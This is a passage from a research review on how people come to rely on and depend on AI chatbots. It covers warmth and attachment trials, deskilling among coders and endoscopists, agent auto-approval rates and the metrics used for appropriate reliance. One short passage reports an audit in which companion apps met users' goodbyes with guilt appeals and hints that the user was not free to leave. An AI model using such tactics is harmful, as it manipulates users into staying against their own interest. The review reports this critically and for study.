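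The exact shape of the curve is less certain. A cubic has four coefficients, so it can fit almost any pattern in the averages of five groups, and the position of its peak between two tested doses is only an estimate. A negative b₂ could also mean that the benefit of warmth levels off without falling. The most direct test of a fall would compare the λ = 0.5 and λ = 1 groups, but one of the main checks on the curves combined them. Several outcomes had similar curves, but they are not independent evidence because they came from the same people talking to the same model.

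The most appealing level of warmth was close to that of ordinary chatbots. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the median 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as their own model at λ = 0.27. A company that adjusted its chatbot's warmth to get the best ratings could end up close to the level that produces the most attachment, without intending to.

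### Liking less and wanting more

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to seek it out or continue. The two usually go together, but wanting can persist as liking fades, as when someone keeps gambling although it has become less fun. Kirk and colleagues looked for a milder version of this pattern. They measured liking with ratings of engagingness and likeability, and wanting with separation distress.

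After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions of the AI 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference was only 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions had fallen by 0.17 points per session, while those of the cold versions had risen by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people finding the cold versions more engaging over time.

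Averaged over the month, the warm versions also improved people's mood during a conversation by 2.9 points more than the cold versions, but this benefit shrank too. Ratings of helpfulness stayed about the same, so people do not seem to have become less satisfied with everything about the AI.

These results can't show whether liking changed nonlinearly over time, because Kirk and colleagues' equation assumes that ratings change by the same amount in every session. It therefore can't show whether the novelty wore off quickly and then levelled off. The data also don't support extending the equation far beyond the experiment, where it would predict that the difference in engagingness disappears around the thirty-first session and then reverses. The equation also assumes that the effect of time varies linearly with λ, so it can't show whether the most appealing level of warmth shifted during the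 month.

Separation distress rose by an average of 1.9 points per week. It rose faster with warmer versions, by another 0.6 points per week for each unit of λ.

However, most of the rise in distress happened in the final week. Each Friday, people rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". On the first three Fridays they expected to talk to the AI again on Monday, but on the fourth they were about to lose access to it, so the statement had a different meaning.

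A straight line can hide this difference. If, hypothetically, average distress were 40 points for three weeks and 46.4 in the fourth, the best-fitting line would rise by 1.92 points per week, almost exactly the reported rate, even though nothing changed until the final week. The weekly rate is therefore not enough to tell a gradual build-up of attachment from a reaction to losing access. The reaction could still matter, since distress at losing the AI is part of emotional dependence. To separate the two explanations, researchers could randomly assign people to end their conversations after one, two, three or four weeks, and compare the groups' distress on their last day.

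As people became sadder about losing the AI, they felt less close to it. Perceived understanding fell by 1.7 points per week, and fell faster with warmer versions. This is evidence against the simple explanation that people became sadder because their relationship with the AI kept getting better.

### How many people showed the pattern

Averages can hide how individuals change, so Kirk and colleagues next estimated each person's trends in liking and wanting. They sorted people into four groups by whether each trend went up or down.

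| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 44.8% | 12.7% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.4% | 19.1% |

They describe the 23% whose liking fell while their wanting rose as showing signals of dependency formation. This does not mean that 23% of people became dependent. The group would include both someone whose liking fell by a fraction of a point and whose distress rose from 5 to 8, and someone who had become very unhappy at the thought of losing the AI.

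The method can also easily count a person as someone whose wanting rose. The statistical model pulls each person's estimated trend towards the average, which is sensible with only four ratings per person. Average distress rose, mainly because of the final week, so a person whose own ratings hardly changed could end up with a slightly positive trend.

Wanting rose for 68.2% of people and liking fell for 42.5%. If the two trends were unrelated, about 29% of people (0.682 × 0.425) would have shown both. The actual share was 23%, so wanting and liking tended to move together.

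The differences between randomly assigned groups are more informative, because the same method classified everyone. The dependency-like pattern was more common with the warm versions than with the cold ones. Kirk and colleagues express the difference as a number needed to harm, which in medicine is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one more person to be harmed:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it).

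This number is 20 in one version of the paper and 23 in another, so the shares of people showing the pattern differed by 4 or 5 percentage points. The number was 12 in a comparison between people who had emotional conversations with a warm AI and people who discussed politics with a cold one.

"Harm" is a strong word for these results, because here it refers to the pattern itself and not to any resulting injury. Part of the difference may also come from the warm versions being more engaging at first, which gave their ratings further to fall as the novelty wore off. More people would then end up in the dependency-like group even if warmth had no effect on how their distress changed.

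Lonelier people showed a similar split between liking and wanting. For each standard deviation of worse social health at the start, participants found the AI 2.9 points less engaging but were 3.2 points more interested in AI companionship at the end. Their loneliness came before the trial, so this result doesn't show that the conversations caused the split.

### Saying goodbye

People may say they are sad because it seems polite, or because the question suggested it. Kirk and colleagues therefore also tested behaviour. At the end of the month, they told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them choose between saying goodbye to the AI and finishing immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money.

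About 44% said goodbye. Their average separation distress was 65.6, compared with 35.9 among those who left without saying goodbye, which suggests that the weekly question measured something real.

The test gave less support to the claim that warmth made people more attached. Goodbyes were most common with moderately warm versions, but they were also common with the coldest one, and the overall difference between warm and cold versions was not significant (p = 0.39). Kirk and colleagues suggest that people said goodbye to the coldest version because they were curious how such a formal system would respond. If so, a goodbye is not always a sign of attachment. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5% for the others.

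In the separate study, where people talked to the AI in a single session, 28% said goodbye. The odds of doing so were about twice as high after a month. But Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the studies. People willing to talk to an AI every weekday for a month may have liked AI more from the start, and those who disliked it had more chances to drop out. The comparison fits the idea that attachment grows with repeated contact, but it is weaker evidence than the comparisons between versions.

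Users of commercial apps sometimes face a more abrupt loss. The companion app Replika once removed its erotic role-play feature, and a study of a Reddit forum found that users reacted with grief, anger and distress. The review *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares these reactions to withdrawal but notes that they may not amount to a diagnosable condition. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that some users also grieve when an update changes their companion's personality. These cases are more realistic than a paid trial, but people who post about a loss are probably more upset than those who don't, so the posts can't show how common such grief is.

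Companion apps may also make leaving harder on purpose. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets (2026)* summarises an audit of six apps, in which five responded to goodbyes with manipulative tactics such as appeals to guilt. According to Harvard D3, a research institute, another tactic was to suggest that the user was not free to leave. The tactics kept people in the conversation longer. Someone who stays after such a message might be attached to the chatbot, but might also be curious, annoyed or polite.

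### Heavy use and dependence

Kirk and colleagues' curves show how people responded to different amounts of warmth. Because everyone followed the same schedule of conversations, the curves don't show what happens when people spend more time with a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines time spent with a chatbot, using a four-week trial with 981 people. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of communicating (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (open-ended, personal or non-personal).

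Across all nine conditions, people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and more likely to report problematic use, and they socialised less with other people. Fang and colleagues did not randomise how much people used the chatbot, so heavy use may not have caused these problems.

Suppose Ruth, who has only asked her chatbot about taxes, takes part in such a trial and starts chatting with it in the evenings. By the end of the month, she uses it for an hour a day and feels she needs it. The long conversations may have made her dependent, or she may have become attached in the first few days and talked for longer as a result. Or her closest friend may have moved away in the second week, leaving her with free evenings and a need for company. All three explanations are consistent with the same correlation between use and dependence.

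Asking about dependence at the start of the trial helps identify people who were already dependent, but it would not rule out either of the last two explanations, because both involve changes during the month. Use and dependence could also feed each other, as trust and reliance do in Lee and See's loop.

Fang and colleagues' comparisons between conditions do not have this problem. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but tended to make them less emotionally dependent. This seems to conflict with Kirk and colleagues' trial, where people who discussed emotional topics were more inclined to act on the AI's advice and to want to talk to it between sessions. However, those topics did not significantly raise separation distress (p = 0.13). The comparison conditions also differed, because Kirk and colleagues used debates about policy, while people in Fang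 and colleagues' open-ended condition could talk about personal matters if they wanted to.

Non-personal conversations were associated with greater dependence among heavy users. This comparison reflects how much people chose to talk as well as the condition they were in, so it is weaker evidence of cause and effect. People who use a chatbot heavily for impersonal tasks may depend on it mainly to get things done.

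Fang and colleagues also had no group without a chatbot, so they could compare voice with text but could not tell how using a chatbot compared with not using one. If participants in all nine groups had become a little lonelier over the month, the cause could have been the chatbot, the time of year or something else that affected them all.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports a smaller trial that did include such a comparison. Researchers assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. A trial this small could have missed a small effect, but it is a warning that people can form a daily habit without being emotionally attached to the activity.

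These trials lasted a month or less. *Living with AI Companions (2026)* surveyed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, twice, about a year apart. Sustained companionship with the characters predicted lower well-being, apparently because people had less contact with other humans. Only 439 of the 1,182 original participants answered the second survey. About a quarter of those 439 (108 people) had stopped using chatbots, a habit that can look hard to break in studies of current users. The analysis adjusted for dropouts, but participants still chose how much companionship to have.

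In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who had used AI heavily before it began reported 11 points more separation distress than those who had rarely or never used it, and 20 points more interest in future AI companionship. This could be because heavy use makes people more susceptible, or because people who find AI appealing use it more. Kirk and colleagues also ran 104 tests of whether particular kinds of people responded more strongly to the combination of warmth and emotional topics. None was significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

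### The dispute over attachment and addiction

Researchers often describe strong feelings about chatbots as attachment or addiction, but both words have stricter meanings in psychology. In a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and co-workers compared those meanings with the evidence. They concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that existing studies do not establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction, according to Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots*.

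In attachment theory, a person attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them when distressed, uses them as a secure base for exploring the world, and gets upset when separated from them. Addiction involves losing control over a behaviour, letting it crowd out other parts of life, or continuing it despite harm. Using a chatbot for reassurance does not necessarily meet either definition.

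The review covers only 12 original studies, two of them preprints, and does not present the list as complete. The detailed records of the first search had been lost, and the included studies had to be checked again. The review also covers very different technologies, from care robots to scripted chatbots and LLMs. Even if a review like this shows that the evidence does not meet a definition of attachment or addiction, some people may still be attached or addicted to a chatbot.

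Kirk and colleagues' trial fills some of the gaps, as the following comparison shows.

| Criterion | Evidence from Kirk and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Wanting to stay close | Warm versions raised the wish to talk between sessions and interest in future AI companionship |
| Turning to it when distressed | People rated their wish to discuss problems with the AI, but nobody recorded whom they turned to |
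| Secure base | Not measured |
| Distress at separation | Warm versions raised it, though much of the increase over time came in the last week |
| Loss of control over use | Not tested, because the researchers set the schedule |
| Crowding out other parts of life | No effect of warmth on loneliness and social connection, but sessions were short |
| Continuing despite harm | Not tested, and warmth had no clear effect on emotional health |

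The trial therefore supports the claim that a chatbot's manner can change some of the feelings that make up attachment, which is a narrower claim than either side of the dispute usually makes. This doesn't contradict Impram and co-workers, because feelings can move by several points on a 100-point scale without becoming a bond that meets all four criteria. A person who talks to an AI for ten minutes a day at a researcher's request also has little opportunity to lose control.

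Kirk and colleagues found no benefit to well-being that would explain why people wanted to continue. After a month, emotional and social health were about the same with warm and cold versions. People who had discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health (0.09 standard deviations) than those who had discussed politics. Compared with people who had just one session, the emotional group was no worse off, while the political group was better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations took up time that people could have spent on something more beneficial. The comparison with people who had one session was also between two separate studies, so it is only suggestive.

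Others think the addiction framework does apply. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose it based on clinical observations, including rare cases in which intensive use may have contributed to psychotic symptoms in vulnerable people. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* describes users who reported that chatbots dominated their thoughts, that they had failed to quit and that they became distressed without access. Immersive role-play was the most common of the three types. These reports are closer to the criteria for addiction than anything in the trials, but they come from people who already felt they had a problem, and can't show how many users have one or whether the chatbot caused it.

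*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* notes that there is no official diagnosis of chatbot addiction, so researchers often adapt criteria from gaming or social media. The time someone spends using a chatbot is not enough to show whether they are dependent on it. According to *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, the same amount of use can go with casual enjoyment or with a central role in managing one's emotions. Milton and colleagues found that young adults' self-reported dependence did not closely match time-based measures of use.

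A direct test of the dispute would have to give people unrestricted access to a chatbot, so that some could lose control of their use. Researchers could then withdraw access at a randomly chosen time and record whether people tried to get it back, whom they turned to instead and how long their distress lasted. Such a trial would be hard to justify ethically if the researchers expected some participants to become addicted, so evidence may have to come from outages and updates that happen anyway.

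## How reliance and skill change over months of use

Dependence can also come from lost skill, and this kind may reinforce itself. As Ruth hands more of her tax questions to the chatbot, she gets less practice answering them. She becomes worse at tax and less sure of herself, so she is more tempted to hand over the next question too.

### The loop and its links

In Gao and Lee's model, a person's preference for automation is their trust in it minus their self-confidence. If Ruth's self-confidence fell, she would therefore rely on the chatbot more even if her trust in it stayed the same. Losing skill could also make her worse at checking the chatbot's answers. If she forgets the rules on deductions, she will notice fewer of its mistakes and may therefore trust it more.

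A loop like this doesn't have to spiral out of control. Suppose Ruth starts delegating 10 more of every 100 questions. Each extra question she delegates costs her 0.4 points on a test of tax skills, and each point she loses leads her to delegate another 0.5 questions. The first 10 questions cost her 4 points, which leads her to delegate 2 more, which costs her another 0.8 points, and so on. The total increase is

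10 / (1 − 0.4 × 0.5) = 12.5 questions.

In this invented example, the feedback adds only 2.5 questions to the original 10, and then her behaviour settles. If each lost point led her to delegate 3 more questions, the product of the two effects would be 1.2, and each round would be larger than the last until she delegated everything. To predict which will happen, researchers would need to measure both effects in the same people. The evidence for the separate links is uneven.

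| Link | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Cheaper or easier help leads people to delegate more | A randomised experiment points this way, but weakly |
| Delegating reduces practice | It depends on how people use the AI |
| Less practice means less skill | Experiments support this for new skills, but field studies of existing skills disagree |
| Less skill lowers self-confidence | Mostly an assumption, and AI may hide the loss |
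| Lower self-confidence increases reliance | Differences between people fit this |
| Less skill makes the AI's errors harder to catch | Test scores suggest this indirectly |

### Learning something new with AI help

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant capable of writing correct code for both tasks. All the developers had up to 35 minutes and were told to work as fast as possible. They then took a quiz on Trio without using AI.

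The developers with AI scored 50% on average and those without it 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions, which test whether people can work out why code fails. People also need this ability to check code written by an AI.

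Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How people used the AI | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code | 19.5 | 39% |
| Relied on it more and more as they went on | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 24 | 68% |
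| Had it write code, then worked to understand the code | 24 | 86% |

People in the last three patterns scored about as well as people without AI, or better, so using AI doesn't necessarily replace practice. But only 26 people had the assistant, an average of about four per pattern, and they chose how to use it. More curious or capable developers may have asked more questions and would have scored well anyway.

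The experiment shows that people failed to gain a skill, not that they lost one they already had. It also doesn't show overreliance, because the AI could do the tasks correctly. Delegating could have been sensible for a developer who would never use Trio again, although on average it saved little time.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people solve logic puzzles by using five clues to put six objects in order. Participants worked alone, then for 20 minutes with or without access to help, then alone again. Each request for help revealed the correct position of one object. A solved puzzle earned 1 point, and each request deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in another.

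The low-cost group asked for help about twice as often as the high-cost group (6.7 requests on average compared with 3.3), but the evidence for a real difference was weak (p < 0.10 on a one-sided test). All three groups got faster with practice. From the first phase to the last, the number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 in the high-cost group and 1.32 in the low-cost group. The difference between the group without AI and the low-cost group was also only weakly significant. In the final phase, all three groups were about equally accurate, but the low-cost group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without AI.

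Wu and colleagues then looked at "solo share", the fraction of the time on a puzzle that a person spent working before asking for help. Someone who asked after 60 seconds and finished after 100 would have a solo share of 0.6. People with a higher solo share gained more skill, even after the researchers accounted for initial ability. When the analysis also included solo share, the number of requests no longer predicted how much people learned.

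This fits the idea that AI harms learning when it replaces a person's own reasoning. But Wu and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to think for longer before asking, so people who enjoyed the puzzles may have both thought for longer and improved more. Solo share also partly measures whether someone used AI at all, because it equals 1 on every puzzle solved without help, and 33 of the 82 people who could ask for help never did.

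When Wu and colleagues used people's performance in the middle phase to predict their final performance without AI, the predictions were too high for those who had used AI in the middle phase and too low for those who had not. If people judge themselves the same way, they may not notice that their skills are falling behind. Shaw and Nave's participants were more confident in their answers when they had a chatbot, even though it was often wrong. AI could therefore keep people confident while their skills decline, which would weaken one part of the loop but leave them less prepared for an outage.

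Neither experiment tested whether people who learned less went on to delegate more. Each covered a single session, so evidence of effects over months has to come from elsewhere. One possible source is competitive programming. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of the practice site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025 and linked them to the entrants of two competitions that prohibit AI. The patterns were consistent with qualifying rounds admitting people who used AI to support their practice and excluding those who used it to replace practice. If so, anyone who studied only the competitors could conclude that AI does not harm skill, because the people it had harmed would not have qualified.

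### Doctors with and without AI

Researchers can test whether people lose existing skills by studying endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. During a colonoscopy, endoscopists look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. A standard measure of their performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

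*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. The share in which endoscopists found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

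This study avoids two problems that affect most data on AI use. The AI switched on or off automatically according to the date, so doctors did not choose it for the harder cases. Budzyń and colleagues also included only endoscopists who had worked in both periods, so the fall didn't come from worse doctors joining. Overreliance on the AI's advice can't explain the fall either, because the AI gave no advice in the examinations they compared. If the AI caused the fall, it must have changed how doctors worked without it.

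The mix of patients, however, may have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The later patients were slightly younger, and doctors find adenomas much less often in people under 60. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall in adenoma detection after adjusting for age and sex. They could not adjust for every difference, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

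In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI. This was more than on days without AI but less than the 28.4% found before AI arrived, although the difference from 28.4% was not statistically significant. A change in patients could have lowered detection on both kinds of day. Doctors could also have become less skilled or attentive, with the AI making up for only part of the loss.

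*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The researchers counted the examinations in which doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across, a measure that does not require laboratory analysis.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was gone |
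|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. After they stopped using it, neither group did significantly better or worse than before they had it. The apparent improvement from 31.9% to 36.3% almost vanished once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor did each examination.

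For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after they stopped using the AI were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the study does not rule out a substantial loss. The result is harder to reconcile with a loss as large as Budzyń and colleagues' best estimate, an odds ratio of 0.69, although the two studies measured different things.

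Both results could be right, because Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors who were still using AI on other days, while Pedersen and colleagues studied doctors who no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may be temporary. A doctor who gets used to AI marking polyps may look less carefully on a day without it, then recover the old habit once AI is gone altogether. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved across less of the screen when they had AI. If this is the explanation, the doctors became less attentive without losing their skill, and the harm could reverse fairly quickly.

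The trial could also have missed a small loss of skill. The inexperienced doctors did their last-phase examinations an average of 17 months after their first-phase ones, and ordinary practice may have improved their skills in that time. Three of them also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

Other evidence is limited. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and co-workers in which detection without AI did not decline. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six endoscopists, found that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better.

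### Experienced users of coding agents

Software companies can observe delegation on a much larger scale. Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, used to ask for permission before each action by default, but users could choose to approve all actions automatically. The Decoder reports from Anthropic's 2026 data that new users did this in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used Claude Code for around 750 sessions did it in more than 40%.

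*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026, as reposted by The Greek Courier) describes the rise as gradual and suggests that trust built up steadily. It adds that some people may simply have changed the settings to suit their preferences as they got to know the product. The published curve shows the number of sessions on a logarithmic scale, where a steady rise would mean that each further session adds less, which is the levelling-off described in the first section.

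The rise may also reflect who keeps using the product. Suppose half of new users consistently auto-approve in 40% of their sessions, and the other half never do. The average for new users is 20%. If everyone in the second half stops using the product before reaching 750 sessions, the average among the remaining users is 40%, although nobody's behavior has changed. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to compare early and late sessions of the same users.

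Experienced users approve more actions automatically, but this does not mean that they stopped paying attention. They interrupted Claude in about 9% of its work steps, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in strategy. Users who let the agent run have to stop a bad action by interrupting it instead of refusing permission in advance. The higher rate could mean closer supervision, but experienced users might also give Claude harder work that goes wrong more often.

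We can't tell overreliance from justified delegation without knowing how often people let harmful or mistaken actions through and how much time they saved. Anthropic thought people gave its models less freedom than the models could handle, which would make underreliance the more common problem. But a model that can finish a long task may still make serious mistakes on some attempts.

Approval rates are also hard to interpret when users do review each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that people approve 97% of permission requests and warns that reviewing can become a habit. It also notes that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 requests are harmful. A careful reviewer would refuse those 30 and approve 97%. Someone who refused 30 at random would also approve 97%, but would let about 29 harmful ones through.

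Auto mode, now the default on most plans, lets Claude work for longer without these requests. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in people using its agent more, says auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. If so, giving up manual review is not overreliance. The new default makes later usage data less informative about trust, because people who never change their settings will delegate more than they would have before.

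None of these figures show whether programmers are losing their skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation (2026)* describes the general problem that companies' usage data cover many people but don't record what they learn, while controlled studies measure learning in far fewer people.

### Three surveys in six months

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months. The three waves had 21, 36 and 23 respondents.

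| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI daily | 52% | 64% | 96% |
| Usually thought first, then searched the internet, then asked ChatGPT | 14% | 26% | 39% |
| Usually worked with paper, sketches and books | 38% | 17% | 22% |
| Average rating of AI's reliability (1 to 8) | 4.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

People dropped out between waves and others joined. Given the sample sizes, at least 15 people in the second wave had not answered the first, and at least 13 people in the second wave did not answer the third. This turnover could explain even the largest change in the table, the rise in daily AI use from 11 of 21 people in the first wave to 22 of 23 in the third. If the 11 daily users stayed, and 11 of the other 12 people in the third wave were newcomers who already used AI daily, the survey would have produced the same percentages without anyone changing how often they used AI.

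Many respondents probably did start using AI more, as people were doing elsewhere. But Hümmer and colleagues used a convenience sample, had no comparison group and ran no statistical tests. The share of students also rose from 43% of respondents in the first wave to 61% in the third. The reliability ratings seem to rise and then level off, but this could be chance, since there are only three averages and they come from partly different groups of people.

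The study also reports that accuracy fell from 95.2% on the easiest of four maths problems to 47.8% on the hardest, where respondents also doubted that they could prove their answers correct. This is a reason to worry about verification, but it doesn't show that anyone lost skill over the six months.

The changes in working methods are also ambiguous. Fewer people relied on paper and books, but the most common method in the last wave still began with people thinking on their own. Whether they got less practice depends on how long they thought before turning to ChatGPT, as in Wu and colleagues' puzzles.

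### A curve across 9,000 people

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn propose that reliance on AI first rises and then falls as people learn about it. In their account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little overestimate it, and those who know a lot understand its limits. They tested this with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan.

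Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aeroplane belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten more. In those ten, most participants saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst after answering. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong, and participants could then change their answer.

Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI from their familiarity with it, their experience of using it or of programming, and two knowledge questions. In their statistical model, people with the lowest scores switched their answers 20% of the time after advice from an AI. The rate peaked at 25% among people with more background and fell to 16% among those with the highest scores. They interpret this as slight aversion to AI among people with the least background, overreliance among those with somewhat more,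 and then a levelling-off as people become better at judging when to use it.

The rise and fall is statistically significant, but its shape is less certain. The fitted curve is a parabola on the model's scale, so it cannot level off after its peak. The simple averages do level off, after peaking at a score of about 0.2. According to the published coefficients, the fitted curve peaks at about 0.42, and at least three-quarters of participants scored below that. The curve falls to 16% only at a score of 1, but nobody in the sample scored above 0.86, where it gives about 19%.

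A person who switches to a correct answer has used the advice well, so switching alone doesn't show overreliance either. But if the advice was right only about half the time, even people with the least background in AI relied on it too much. They had no way to know how often it was right, because Horowitz and Kahn described the AI either as extensively tested or as still in training. Among people who had done badly during practice, those with more background in AI were better at accepting the AI's corrections and rejecting its mistakes, which is stronger evidence of good judgement.

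The experiment also bears on the link between self-confidence and reliance. People who got every practice round wrong switched their answers more than 25% of the time after advice from an AI, while people who got every round right switched 18% of the time. The loop predicts this difference, but practice scores reflect skill as well as self-confidence, and switching makes more sense for someone who is bad at the task. Horowitz and Kahn did not manipulate participants' self-confidence or follow participants after the experiment.

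For the same reason, the curve doesn't show how one person's reliance changes with experience. Each participant took part only once, so the low, middle and high points of the curve represent different people. Those with the most background may have been programmers who were sceptical from the start. In the following invented example, everyone who gained experience came to rely on AI more.

| Background in AI | Switching rate before gaining experience | Switching rate now |
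|---|---|---|
| Little | 20% | 20% |
| Some | 23% | 25% |
| A lot | 12% | 16% |

A survey taken now would find 20%, 25% and 16%, matching Horowitz and Kahn's curve, although nobody's reliance had risen and then fallen. Horowitz and Kahn adjusted for education, age and attitudes to AI, among other things, but they could not know how the same people would have behaved earlier. To test whether experience itself produces the curve, researchers could give randomly chosen beginners different amounts of training in AI and repeat the aeroplane task with each person as they learned.

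## How overreliance is measured from people's decisions

Counting the answers Ruth accepts from her chatbot is not enough to tell whether she overrelies on it. She might have reached some of them without help, and accepting others might have been sensible even though they turned out to be wrong. To identify answers people would have reached anyway, researchers usually have them answer each question twice, once before seeing the AI's answer and once after.

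### Answering before and after advice

Psychologists first used this kind of experiment to study how people take advice from each other. A person answers a question, hears an advisor's answer and then gives a final answer. Ibrahim and colleagues say the AI version became common around 2020. In it, the advisor is usually a model that picks one of a few labels, such as "genuine" or "fake" for a hotel review. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, which roughly means following an AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. Twenty of the studies had people decide in two or more steps.

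The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the AI's. The switching rate covers only the cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's, and is the share in which they changed to the AI's answer. When the answers are numbers, researchers can use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If Ruth expects a refund of $1,000, the chatbot's estimate is $2,000, and she settles on $1,400, she has moved $400 of the $1,000 gap between the two figures. The weight of advice is therefore 400/1,000, or 0.4. It would be 0 if she ignored the chatbot and 1 if she adopted its figure.

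None of these measures shows overreliance by itself. People can agree with an AI without relying on it. If a person is right on 70% of two-choice questions, an AI is right on 80%, and their errors are independent, their answers will match 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), even if the person never sees the AI's answers. The switching rate leaves out these coincidences, but it counts a switch to a wrong answer the same as a switch to a right one. The weight of advice also doesn't account for the correct answer. Ruth's weight of 0.4 is too low if her refund is really $2,000 and too high if it is $1,000.

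Asking people for a first answer may also change how they behave, because they may cling to it. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) add that many real decisions don't include an independent first answer, so they study a design in which people see the question and the advice together. This design is more realistic, but it can't show whether the advice changed anyone's mind.

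### Two ratios for appropriate reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two ratios that take account of who was right. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch when they were wrong and the AI was right:

RAIR = switches to right advice / cases where the person was wrong and the AI right.

Relative self-reliance is how often people hold firm when they were right and the AI was wrong:

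RSR = right answers kept / cases where the person was right and the AI wrong.

Both ratios leave out cases where the AI agrees with the person's first answer, because nobody can tell in those cases whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

In the following invented example, Ruth and her brother each answer 20 two-choice questions about tax before and after seeing the chatbot's answers.

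| First answer | Chatbot's answer | Final answer | Ruth | Her brother |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 9 | 9 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 3 | 5 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 2 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 1 | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 2 |

Ruth and her brother both end up agreeing with the chatbot on 17 of the 20 questions, and both switch to its answer in 6 of their 9 disagreements with it. But Ruth's RAIR is 3/5, or 60%, compared with her brother's 100%, and her RSR is 1/4, or 25%, compared with his 75%. Ruth gets 13 questions right both before and after the advice, because she switches from a wrong answer to the right one three times and from a right answer to a wrong one three times. Her brother goes from 13 right answers to 17.

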